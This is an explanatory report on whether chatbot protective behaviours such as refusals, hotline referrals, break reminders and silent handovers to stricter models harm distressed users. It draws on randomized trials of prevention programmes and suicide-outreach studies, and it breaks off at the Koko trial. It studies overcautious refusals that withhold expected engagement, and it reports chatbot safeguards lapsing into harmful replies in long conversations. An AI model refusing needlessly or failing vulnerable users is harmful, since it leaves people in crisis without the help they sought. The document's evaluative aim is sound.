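# Detecting when AI safety behaviours harm the users they are meant to protect

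## What protective behaviours are and what would count as net harm

People use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for advice and comfort as well as for search and coding, so at any moment some users are in serious distress. Developers have responded by building in protective behaviours. A protective behaviour is anything an AI system does or withholds to protect the user it is talking to, such as refusing to describe methods of self-harm or giving out a hotline number. The term does not cover rules that protect third parties, such as a refusal to help with a cyberattack.

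These behaviours can also harm users. Someone who writes about a terrible night and gets a hotline number in reply may call it and find help, or may conclude that nobody wants to listen. Researchers cannot tell from the chat log which happens more often. Doctors call harm caused by an intervention meant to help *iatrogenic*, and they have long found it hard to detect without a controlled comparison.

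### The behaviours in use

Seven kinds are common. Most of the wordings quoted here date from 2025, and companies keep adjusting them.

- A refusal declines a request or a topic. The hard form is a flat message such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", while the soft form steers the conversation to something else. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, count both as refusals, since either way the user does not get the engagement that the context led them to expect.
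- A crisis referral directs a user who may be at risk to a hotline, an emergency service or a professional. The journalist Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, tried a message mentioning suicide on ChatGPT and got the advice to "please contact a mental health professional, a crisis helpline or a trusted person", along with 988, the number of the US crisis line. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small detector model over conversations. Signs of suicidal thinking set off a banner with helplines, and so do fictional scenarios about suicide. The banner may also offer a digital safety plan, which Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes as a short plan that users make for moments when such thoughts come up.
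- A non-human reminder is a recurring notice that the user is talking to a machine. New York requires one at least every three hours in a continuing conversation with an AI companion. The enacted text, New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), leaves the wording open, whereas an earlier bill in the New York State Senate dictated the phrase "a computer program and not a human being".
- A break reminder interrupts a long session. The pop-up in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".
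- A disclaimer limits what the user should rely on. Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented characters, has used the line "Treat everything it says as fiction", which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* archives.
- A handover moves the user from the model they chose to a stricter one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced this for signs of acute distress. Later that month the head of ChatGPT, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, gave a wider trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", and explained that the switch is temporary and works message by message. The Decoder reported that users would notice it only if they asked. An explanation from OpenAI, which a user copied into the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, mentions a note under some replies that begins "Used GPT-5".
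- Ending the conversation closes a chat to further messages. In effect the user learns that this chat is over and that a new one is available. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents it as a last resort against persistent abuse. Anthropic built it mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of the model and directs Claude not to use it when a user may be at imminent risk, so it counts as a protective behaviour only at the margin.

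Several of these are scripted responses, which have fixed or nearly fixed wording and are triggered by a detector or a rule. The model writes others new each time. Scripted responses are easier to study because everyone who triggers one gets the same response, but this also means they cannot adapt to the person reading them.

Deaths, lawsuits and legislation explain much of the spread of protective behaviours. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) reports that several people killed themselves after extended conversations with companion chatbots, and that families then filed wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Character.AI. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes a girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy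 Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found twelve enacted state laws as of September, with three in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol that detects suicidal expressions and refers the user to crisis resources. Some laws require more. Oregon's calls for clinical best practices in responding to users who remain suicidal after a referral, and Hawaii's calls for evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts. A company can comply with most of these laws without knowing whether its referrals help anybody.

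### Harmful compared with what

A behaviour causes net harm when the people exposed to it fare worse on balance than they would have under the realistic alternative. Anyone who claims net harm has to name that alternative, because choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion.

Whether a crisis referral that gives a number and drops the subject counts as net harm depends on the realistic alternative. The psychiatrist John Torous, whom Hepburn interviewed, paraphrases the usual chatbot reply to a suicidal message as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." That reply may well be better than ignoring the message or going along with the plan, but it may be worse than giving the same number and staying in the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) prints a sample answer that stays in the conversation with a frightened user who believes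 that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer mentions 988 and then continues, "Let's keep talking." Most people can't get an immediate appointment with a good therapist at two in the morning, so a referral does no harm merely by falling short of that.

In symbols, let Y₁ be how well a person fares with the behaviour and Y₀ how well the same person would have fared under the alternative. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, and the behaviour causes net harm if the sum of these effects over everyone exposed is negative. Some people can be worse off even when the sum is positive. A single user's bad experience therefore shows that harm is possible, and a single user saved by a hotline number shows that benefit is possible, but neither case establishes whether the sum is positive or negative.

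### Firing, liking and faring

People debating chatbot safeguards often conflate whether a safeguard activated when it should have, whether the user liked it, and whether it left the user better off.

Most published figures measure how often models produce protective behaviours. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour in conversations about mental health. OpenAI wrote the standard for that behaviour itself, and outside clinicians reviewed it. The estimate reflects how often the model meets that standard, but doesn't measure what happened to users. The standard is also somewhat imprecise, since the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Research on refusals has had a similar focus. According to Tang and colleagues, developers have mostly scored refusals on single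 exchanges, by whether the model declined the requests it was supposed to.

It is easy to observe whether users like a protective behaviour, but also easy to read too much into their reactions. In randyjmontana's *Popups for "can you take a break"*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user who was switching between documents describes getting a hundredth break reminder in four hours. The complaint is decent evidence that the reminder fired wrongly and annoyed one person, but it doesn't show whether break reminders help people who have been talking to a chatbot all night. Dislike can also fade. One man whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry and sad when ChatGPT sent him elsewhere for help, but later thought it had done the right thing. People can also approve of something harmful. In *Intuition is not evidence*, Wilson and Juarez (2015) recount how prison visits meant to scare teenagers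 away from crime drew praise from film and television while making the teenagers more likely to offend.

### How a trial answers the question about faring

Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ in the same person, since each user either gets the behaviour or does not. If we compare users who saw a crisis message with users who did not, the message will look more harmful than it is, because the users who saw it were in a worse state to begin with. Comparing the same users before and after the message overstates its benefit, because people write to a chatbot at their lowest point and many would feel better the next day whatever it answered.

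A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. Half of the users who set off a detector might get the standard referral, while the other half get the number and a reply that continues the conversation. Given enough people, the two groups will be alike in everything else, including how desperate they were, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the reply. The second group's treatment is the comparison condition, the trial's version of the stated alternative.

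Wilson and Juarez argue that assigning help at random, which many people find wrong, is unethical only if one already knows that the help works, and that giving everyone an untested treatment may be just as hard to defend. A trial can also give everyone some version of the help. They cite a resilience programme that the US Army made mandatory for all troops. Without a control group, the Army lost the chance to learn whether the programme worked, did nothing or did harm. A statute that prescribes the same reminder for every user carries a similar risk.

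A trial also needs an outcome measure, which records how people fare afterwards, for example their distress a week later, whether they harmed themselves, or whether they made contact with care. A proxy measure is easier to collect and stands in for the outcome. Complaints, satisfaction ratings, compliance with a policy and clicks on "This was helpful" are all proxies. A proxy is useful as long as it changes with the outcome, and there are specific reasons to doubt that it does for protective behaviours. A curt referral may produce more clicks on a hotline link than a warm one because it leaves the user nothing else to do. Complaints come from people who are still around and willing to write, so they miss users who closed the app and told nobody.

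### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 1% are at risk of suicide. A detector scans their conversations and flags 64% of the users who are at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 98% of those who are not (its specificity). These rates are from a real classifier that Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* to find crisis posts on a peer-support app.

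| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,400 | 19,800 | 26,200 |
| Not flagged | 3,600 | 970,200 | 973,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 6,400 of the 26,200 flags, about 24%, are correct. The other 19,800 are false positives, users the detector flags although they are not at risk. They outnumber the correct flags because 2% of the many users who are not at risk is more than 64% of the few who are. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how rare the risk is. In the classifier's test sample, 90% of flags were correct, which at these error rates implies that about a fifth of the sample were crisis posts. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that were the share at risk, the same detector would correctly flag 960 users and wrongly flag 19,970, so fewer than 5% of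 its flags would be correct.

Now let every flag set off a crisis referral. Say that it brings each person at risk a benefit *b* and costs each false positive *c*, both measured against the stated alternative. The net effect is 6,400*b* − 19,800*c*, which is positive only if *b* is more than about 3.1 times *c*. (With 0.15% at risk, the ratio rises to about 21.)

Whether 3.1 is a high bar depends on the behaviour, so the same detector can justify showing a banner but not shutting down the conversation. A banner above the chat briefly irritates a user who is flagged by mistake, and a modest benefit to correctly flagged users easily outweighs that. If the flag instead shuts down the conversation, *c* includes whatever the user was getting from it, which may be a lot for a lonely person.

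So far, the only people harmed are those whom the detector flagged by mistake. But *b* could also be negative for some of the people at risk, for instance because they take the referral as a rejection and stop telling anyone. Suppose this happens to a fifth of them, and each loses as much as each of the others gains. Then 5,120 people gain *b* and 1,280 lose it, which leaves 3,840*b* to set against the harm from false positives, so *b* must now exceed 5.2 times *c*. If half are harmed, the gains and losses among people at risk cancel out, and the behaviour does net harm however small *c* is. If each harmed person loses three times what a helped person gains, the same happens when a quarter are harmed.

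Better detection does not fix this. Perfect specificity would eliminate all 19,800 false positives but would not reduce the losses among people at risk. If the average effect on people at risk is negative, raising sensitivity from 64% to 90% could increase the total harm by extending the protective behaviour to another 2,600 of them. The detector's accuracy statistics would not show this harm, because each of those flags counts as a correct detection.

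### The cost of a missing safeguard

The table also includes 3,600 people who are at risk and get no referral. For some of them, a referral could save their lives. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which the company published after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases", concedes that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide and, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also found that its filters had missed content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. When Hepburn typed to Claude that she was suicidal and needed help, she got a notice that she had reached her message limit. Even a clumsy referral may be much better than responses like these.

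Deaths also need to be weighted differently from annoyance. Suppose the referral makes the average flagged user feel slightly worse that evening but prevents one death among the 6,400. A study that measured only mood would find harm. Yet few people would trade a life for 26,200 slightly better evenings, and once the death is given anything like its proper weight, the referral does no net harm. A protective behaviour can therefore be acceptable even if it slightly lowers average well-being.

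This defence holds only if the referral prevents the death. If it instead causes a death among the 6,400, it is a net harm under the same weighting, however much convenience the other users gained. People who agree on every count in the table may still disagree about how many bad evenings or lost conversations would outweigh a small chance of saving someone. Researchers who want to test a safeguard fairly should state their own value judgement on this before they see the results.

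## Well-meant prevention programmes that randomized trials found harmful

Long before chatbots existed, researchers ran randomized trials of programmes meant to keep children out of trouble or protect people from distress. Most of the programmes did some good or made no measurable difference. A few left people worse off, and participants in the best known of these remembered it fondly.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

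Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard professor of medicine and social ethics, had read that 80% of the men leaving a Massachusetts reformatory offended again. He concluded that reforming delinquents was mostly futile, and that a steady adult friend might stop a boy from becoming one. In 1935 he founded a study to test the idea. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Cohort Profile* as the first randomized experiment in criminology.

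Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police referred 1,953 boys, and the study took 650 of them, aged 5 to 13, from working-class districts of Cambridge and Somerville. Teachers considered about half of them "difficult" and half "average", a mix chosen so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and father's occupation, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would enter the programme. Cabot had first planned to rely on matching alone, but he came to think it insufficient because it balances only measured characteristics.

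From June 1939 to the end of 1945, paid counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys in reading and arithmetic, took them on trips, encouraged them to join the YMCA and go to summer camp, and advised their families. The control boys got no special services.

The randomization had some flaws. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, report that eight boys joined pairs only after the programme had begun, and that 40 brothers went to whichever group the first brother had drawn. When wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the sample to 253 pairs in 1942, they kept the groups comparable by dropping each treated boy's match along with him. The criminologist Gottfredson went back to the original data and found the control boys slightly better off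 at the start on 19 of 20 variables. These gaps were small, but they could account for a little of the difference in later outcomes.

Researchers have followed up the participants four times.

| Follow-up | Age | Treated group compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 14–22 | 96 against 92 had appeared in court, on 264 against 216 charges |
| 1956 | 22–30 | 107 against 95 had been convicted of a serious crime; 315 against 344 convictions in total |
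| 1975–79 | 45–53 by the end | Worse on several measures of crime, health and work |
| 2016–18 | 84–92 by the end | 231 against 215 had died |

The 1948 figures cover all 325 pairs, and the later ones cover the remaining 253. None of the differences in the first two follow-ups was statistically significant (larger than chance alone would usually produce). If the research had stopped in 1956, the programme would have seemed ineffective but harmless.

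Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, went back to the men in the 1970s and located records for 98% of them. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the treated men had not done better on any outcome. They were significantly more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, to find their work unsatisfying, and to have died before age 35. Among men who had committed at least one crime, the treated men were also more likely to have committed another. In a recording on Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord recalls being so surprised that she redid the whole analysis.

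The finding on crime covers only men who had already offended. The programme may have affected which men offended, so the coin toss no longer guarantees that the offenders in the two groups were alike. McCord also looked at many outcomes, which makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. But chance should also have produced some results in the programme's favour, and she found none.

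McCord's son, the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, told Freakonomics Radio that the longer a boy had been in the programme, the more likely he was to come to harm. Boys who went to summer camp more than once also offended more than boys who went once. Although researchers usually treat such a dose pattern as evidence of cause and effect, it is much weaker evidence here than the comparison between the two groups, because nobody randomized how much of the programme each boy got. Counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they may well have picked the ones who worried them most.

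### What the death records added

Seventy-two years after the programme ended, Welsh and colleagues searched death records to see whether the treated men had continued to die earlier than the control men. They confirmed the deaths of 91% of the treated men and 85% of the control men. Part of that gap comes from men they could not trace, 13 in the control group and five in the treated group. Among the men they did trace, 93% of the treated group and 90% of the control group had died.

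Comparing matched pairs, the researchers estimated that the treated men's risk of having died was 1.05 times that of the control men. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 0.99 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no difference). But this ratio is not very informative for a group whose surviving members were around 90, because once nine in ten control men have died, it can hardly exceed 1.1, however much earlier the treated men died.

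At any given age, the treated men died at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of the control men, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. The median age at death was 69 in the treated group and 70 in the control group, which does not support Wilson and Juarez's claim that the treated boys died five years sooner on average.

Welsh and colleagues conclude that the higher mortality seen among treated men in middle age did not persist. That is a fair reading of a non-significant result, but the data cannot rule out a moderate harm. The youngest cut-off they tested was 40, whereas McCord's finding concerned deaths before 35. Eighteen treated and 14 control men died before 40, too few to settle the question. Farrington and Hawkins, whose comment Welsh and colleagues cite, suspect that the harm McCord found was rather weak to begin with. The study is still good evidence that years of friendly attention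 failed to help these boys, and moderate evidence that it had hurt them by middle age.

### Grateful participants

About two thirds of the treated men felt the project had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). McCord's research assistant recalled men telling him, without being asked, that they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

Each of these men had to guess how his life would have gone without a counsellor, and people who like their counsellor tend to guess that it would have gone worse. The opinions also came only from men who were alive and willing to talk, and 48 of the 506 had died by 1976.

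Some of the grateful men may well have stayed out of prison because of a counsellor, even if the programme did harm on average. Continued attendance doesn't show that a programme helps on average either. Gregory Boyle, a priest who runs a large rehabilitation programme for gang members in Los Angeles, told Freakonomics Radio that no gang member would come through the door if it didn't help. He may be right about his own programme, but the boys in Cambridge and Somerville also kept seeing their counsellors for years.

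### Prison visits

Scared Straight programmes take teenagers at risk of offending into prisons, where inmates tell them, often shouting, what life inside is like. The visits are short, sometimes a single session. Wilson and Juarez cite seven randomized studies in which the teenagers who went were on average 13% more likely to commit crimes in the following months than those who did not. Petrosino and colleagues have reviewed these experiments several times for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They estimate that the odds of offending were about 1.7 times as high for teenagers who went as for the control group. If 30% of a control group offended, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 42% of the teenagers who went offended, so the two figures roughly agree if the 13% is a difference in percentage points.

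Only two of the seven studies found a significant harm on their own. The other five were inconclusive, but their results were also in the direction of harm. If the visits had no effect, all seven results would be in that direction less than 1% of the time. A reader who considered the five inconclusive studies separately could have concluded that there was no problem, and only pooling the results showed otherwise.

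Nobody knows for certain why the visits backfire. Even a small harm per teenager adds up when a programme is popular. Wilson and Juarez cite an estimate that the visits led 6,500 teenagers in New Jersey alone to commit crimes.

### Debriefing after trauma

In psychological debriefing, people go over a traumatic event and how they felt about it, within hours or days of the event. It rests on the plausible idea that talking early prevents lasting distress. The best-known form, critical incident stress debriefing, is held in small groups of paramedics, firefighters or others who have been through the same event. Employers have often made it compulsory.

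Two British trials did most to turn opinion against psychological debriefing. In 1997 Bisson and colleagues reported on 133 burns patients, some of them randomly assigned to a debriefing session. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress at the start, so the session probably doesn't account for the whole difference. In 2000 Mayou and colleagues published a three-year follow-up of people injured in road accidents. Those who were very distressed at first mostly recovered without debriefing but stayed distressed if they had been debriefed, although this result comes from a small subgroup.

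Defenders of debriefing object that these trials tested a single session with an individual patient, whereas the method was designed for groups of emergency workers as part of a longer support programme. The objection limits what the trials show about the original method, but it is not evidence that the original method works.

### Lessons for whole classes

Universal programmes go to everyone in a school or year group, whether or not they have a problem. Most pupils, like the false positives in the earlier example, therefore have little to gain and might be harmed.

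The MYRIAD trial, which Kuyken and colleagues reported in 2022, randomly assigned 85 British schools, with more than 8,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, to give ten mindfulness lessons or continue their usual teaching of social and emotional skills. A year later the two groups were practically identical, with a difference in risk of depression of 0.005 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.06). A companion analysis found slightly worse depression and well-being scores among mindfulness pupils already at risk of mental health problems, though the researchers judged these differences too small to matter clinically. Because the control schools were already teaching emotional skills, the trial does not show how mindfulness lessons compare with no such teaching.

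WISE Teens was an eight-week course that taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment developed for people with severe difficulties in managing their emotions. Harvey and colleagues (2023) compared the course with ordinary lessons among more than 1,000 Australian pupils. Immediately afterwards, pupils who took the course reported more depression and anxiety and worse relationships with their parents than those who had ordinary lessons. Most of these differences had faded six months later, but the poorer relationships with parents persisted. The therapy has a good record with patients who seek it out, but its skills apparently did not transfer well to a classroom of mostly healthy teenagers, and trials with patients could not have shown this.

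### DARE and the difference between useless and harmful

In Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE), a uniformed police officer teaches schoolchildren about the dangers of drugs and alcohol. The evidence suggests that the programme has little or no effect on drug use, although critics often list it alongside Scared Straight as one that backfired. West and O'Neal pooled 11 studies in 2004 and estimated the effect at 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.08.

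An interval that narrow and that close to zero is strong evidence that a programme has almost no effect, good or bad. The estimate for deaths in the Cambridge-Somerville study was also not significant, but its interval was wide enough to include a 41% higher death rate. Summaries often report both kinds of result as "no significant effect", even though an interval as wide as the Cambridge-Somerville one leaves serious harm possible.

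An ineffective programme can still do net harm if it replaces something better. *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful*, a Scientific American article by psychologists who reanalysed the evidence, makes this criticism of DARE, which has had a budget in the millions and has spread around the world. The criticism fails if schools would otherwise have spent the time and money on something equally ineffective.

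### How often programmes do harm

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how common harm is. For crime prevention, better evidence comes from fifteen Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews of programmes aimed at individuals, from parent training to boot camps. The reviews include 574 studies with control groups and 645 separate estimates of an effect on offending. Of those estimates, 22 (3.4%) showed significant harm, about 61% showed no significant effect, and about 36% showed a benefit. About one in 26 studies found a significant harm.

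Harmful results were more common for some kinds of programme than others. They appeared in two of the seven Scared Straight studies and five of the 32 boot camp studies, but in only one of the 53 studies of school anti-bullying programmes. Seven of the 15 kinds of programme had no harmful results.

There are several reasons to think that 3.4% is too low:

- Harmful results tend to stay in drawers. Fifteen of the 22 came from dissertations and government reports that no journal had published. The reviewers searched for such documents, but they can't have found all of them.
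- The count includes only effects on crime. A programme that left offending unchanged and made people depressed or alcoholic would count as having no effect.
- Small studies miss real harms. Five of the seven Scared Straight studies count as showing no effect, although the pooled result is harmful.
- Most evaluations follow people for only six to twelve months. The Cambridge-Somerville study would have passed as ineffective for its first 30 years.

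This figure may also be too high. At the usual significance threshold, a programme with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful. Chance alone would therefore produce about 16 harmful results if none of the 645 effects were real, or about ten if all the beneficial effects were real and the rest were zero. Roughly half to three quarters of the 22 harmful results could thus be due to chance. Ten of the 22 studies also reported neutral or good results on other outcomes, so a programme with a harmful effect on offending is not always harmful overall.

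However, chance does not easily explain the clusters of harmful results. If boot camps had no effect, five or more harmful results in 32 studies would occur about once in a thousand times. But in some of the studies of juvenile boot camps, the control group got drug counselling and schooling while the boot camp group spent more of its time on physical drill. So those camps may have been worse than good services but no worse than no programme at all.

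### A second look at the accused treatments

In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld listed a number of therapies that he thought potentially harmful. In 2021 Alex Williams of the University of Kansas and colleagues checked how well the evidence supported him. They collected every randomized trial they could find, more than 70 in all, and extracted over 560 statistical results. The University of Kansas's *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* reports their conclusions about five of the treatments.

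| Treatment | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Scared Straight | Probably harmful |
| Critical incident stress debriefing | Probably harmful |
| DARE | Harm unlikely, no good evidence of benefit |
| Grief counselling | Harm unlikely, may well help |
| Boot camps for conduct disorder | Too little data to judge |

Only two of the five accusations of harm held up, and grief counselling may in fact help. Withdrawing it in 2007 because of the list would probably have deprived bereaved people of something useful. The verdict on boot camps seems to conflict with the cluster of harmful results above, but the Kansas team included only randomized trials, while the 32 boot camp studies included weaker designs.

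The team also doubted the trials themselves. Fewer than a fifth of the statistics came with enough information to check them. Most trials compared the treatment with no treatment, which Scientific American calls the weakest possible comparison, because almost any attention can look good next to none. The results for Scared Straight and debriefing are more damning because both seem to have failed even this test.

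### What to expect of an untested intervention

If all we know about a new programme is that sensible people designed it to help, the crime-prevention figures suggest that it will most likely show neither a benefit nor a significant harm, and that a benefit is about ten times as likely as a significant harm. It would therefore be wrong to presume that the programme does harm or, as people usually do, that it must do some good.

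The figures do not carry over directly to chatbots, because a hotline banner takes a few seconds to read, whereas Cabot's counsellors spent years working with their boys. But some of the prison visits and debriefings that did harm lasted only a single session. Small interventions can also do good. Wilson and Juarez describe an experiment in which struggling first-year students learned that many people start badly and then improve, and watched a video of older students whose grades had gone up. Over the next year, they got better grades than a control group, and fewer of them dropped out. Since a short message can have lasting effects, it is reasonable to check whether the ones chatbots show are harming users.

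Testing an intervention for harm can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. A trial costs about the same whether the chance of harm is 4% or 40%, and it also identifies interventions that do nothing, which are more common than harmful ones and could be replaced with something better. Trials are most valuable for interventions that reach many people, because harm too small for any one person to notice can add up to a large total.

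Some people concluded from McCord's results that society should stop trying to help. In 2007 an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited her study before Congress while arguing against a bill to expand gang prevention. McCord's son, Sayre-McCord, thinks this reverses the lesson of her work. He compares her study to the case of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Doctors responded by testing drugs more carefully, but kept prescribing them. The Campbell reviews contain no significantly harmful result for seven kinds of programme, including mentoring, the modern form of what Cabot's counsellors did.

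## Trials of crisis messages, hotline referrals and online suicide prevention

Researchers have also run randomized trials of written messages to people who may be thinking about suicide, and some of these messages resemble what chatbots now send. Only one of the trials was large enough to compare rates of self-harm, and it found more self-harm among people offered online help than among people who were not.

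### The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial

Dialectical behaviour therapy, on which the WISE Teens course is based, reduces repeated self-harm among volunteers who attend individual and group sessions. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial tested two cheaper programmes that a health system could offer by online message to everyone at risk. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) set out the design in advance in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*.

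Patients at the participating American health systems routinely fill in a depression questionnaire, which includes a question about how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of death or of hurting themselves. When adults who used the system's online messaging answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day", software immediately assigned them at random to one of three groups. It assigned 18,882 people at four health systems between 2015 and 2018.

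- Patients in usual care kept whatever treatment they had. The researchers never contacted them, so they did not know about the trial.
- Patients in care management got regular messages from a mental health clinician, who asked them to complete a short scale of suicide risk and recommended follow-up according to the score. Someone with a specific plan, for example, would get the advice to see a specialist within two working days.
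- Patients in skills training got access to a website that taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing, and "opposite action", which means acting against the urge that a painful emotion brings. A coach sent encouragement after each visit and reminders to people who stayed away.

Both programmes supplemented usual care and lasted up to a year. Each began with a message that expressed concern, described the programme and explained that the patient could decline. Patients who did not reply got up to three rounds of invitations.

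The researchers counted self-harm by searching medical records, insurance claims and state death records for the 18 months after each patient was assigned to a group. This method covers people who never opened a message, whom a questionnaire would have missed. It leaves out self-harm that never came to a doctor's attention, and it includes self-harm without any wish to die, because records rarely distinguish it from a suicide attempt.

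The results appeared in JAMA as *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022).

| Group | Patients analysed | Patients who self-harmed | Share over 18 months | Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 3.10% | |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 3.27% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 3.92% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

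A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so patients offered skills training self-harmed at a rate about 29% higher than patients in usual care. Of the 540 people who harmed themselves, 45 died. The shares are a little higher than a simple division would give, presumably because they allow for patients who left their insurance plan early. (The JAMA abstract prints 3.27% for usual care as well, which looks like a slip. Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10%, which fits the counts.)

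The difference between skills training and usual care was about eight extra people per 1,000 offered the programme, an increase too small for any coach or clinician to have noticed.

### How far to trust the finding

Few patients used the programmes much. In *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, Simon and Shortreed (2021) report that 39% of those offered skills training ever visited the website or contacted the coach, and only 12% were still doing so after three months. Of those offered care management, 31% took part at some point and 26% were still active after three months.

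Low engagement could explain a lack of benefit, but not harm. An ineffective website that most people ignored should have left the groups about equal. If all the extra self-harm occurred among the 39% who engaged, the programme must have raised their risk by about two percentage points, which is large next to a usual-care risk of 3.1%. The invitations and reminders may instead have upset some people who never engaged. But care management began with similar invitations and showed no clear harm, although its interval allows for a 37% increase.

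According to NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), patients who declined a programme had the lowest risk of self-harm, and those who started and stopped within three months had the highest. Simon, the lead investigator, concludes that study teams should stop contacting people who find the messages unhelpful, and need real-time feedback to identify them. That is sensible advice, but the pattern is weak evidence that starting and stopping does harm. As with the summer camps in the Cambridge-Somerville study, nobody randomized how much of the programme people got, and patients whose lives were getting much worse may have been more likely both to quit and to harm themselves. The pattern also appeared in care management, which did not clearly raise the overall risk.

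Differences in detection could also have produced the result. Coaching might have made patients more willing to go to hospital after hurting themselves, or to say there that they had done it on purpose. Recorded self-harm would then rise even if actual self-harm did not. The researchers had planned two further analyses to check for this.

- They counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, where patients have less choice about getting care. The hazard ratio for skills training was 1.34, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.91. This is not statistically significant, but the estimate is no smaller than the main one. The interval is wider because there were fewer such events.
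- They added injuries and poisonings that might have been self-harm but that the medical notes did not confirm. The ratio fell to 1.17, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.41. It would fall like this if coached patients had been more open about their intentions, but also if the wider count included real accidents, which no programme would affect.

The main interval only just excludes 1, so chance could also explain the result. The offer of skills training probably increased self-harm, though perhaps by less than the estimated 29%, and is very unlikely to have prevented much. Simon and Shortreed also checked whether skills training was especially harmful to some patients, comparing groups by diagnosis, past self-harm, frequency of suicidal thoughts and predicted risk. They found no clear differences.

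The low risk among people who declined also distorted the trial's safety monitoring. An ethics board had ruled that interim analyses must leave out patients who actively refused a programme. Late in the trial, one of these analyses gave a warning signal of increased risk. When programmers put the refusers back in, the signal dropped below the threshold and the trial continued. Leaving out refusers had made the programmes look worse than they were, because it removed low-risk people from the two programme groups but nobody from usual care, where patients had no programme to refuse.

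Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested in an editorial alongside the JAMA paper that the delivery may have failed and that the therapies behind the programmes may still be sound. The skills training was a much-reduced version of the original, with four skills, no group sessions and very little human contact. But people deciding whether to send such a programme to thousands of patients need to know how the reduced version performs, because patients would receive that version.

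SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that everyone in the trial could see a mental health specialist, and that the programmes might compare differently for patients who cannot. Many chatbot users may not have that access. A breathing exercise might help someone with no other support more than someone with a therapist, but it could also do them more harm if nobody notices that it has upset them.

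### The Koko trial

Koko is an app on which anonymous users post about stressful situations and other users help them see the situation differently. The average age of users in a separate survey was 18. In August and September 2017, Jaroszewski and colleagues randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. About three quarters of them posted, and the app flagged 1,580 (5.4%) of those who did as possibly at risk of serious and imminent physical harm, from themselves or from an abuser.

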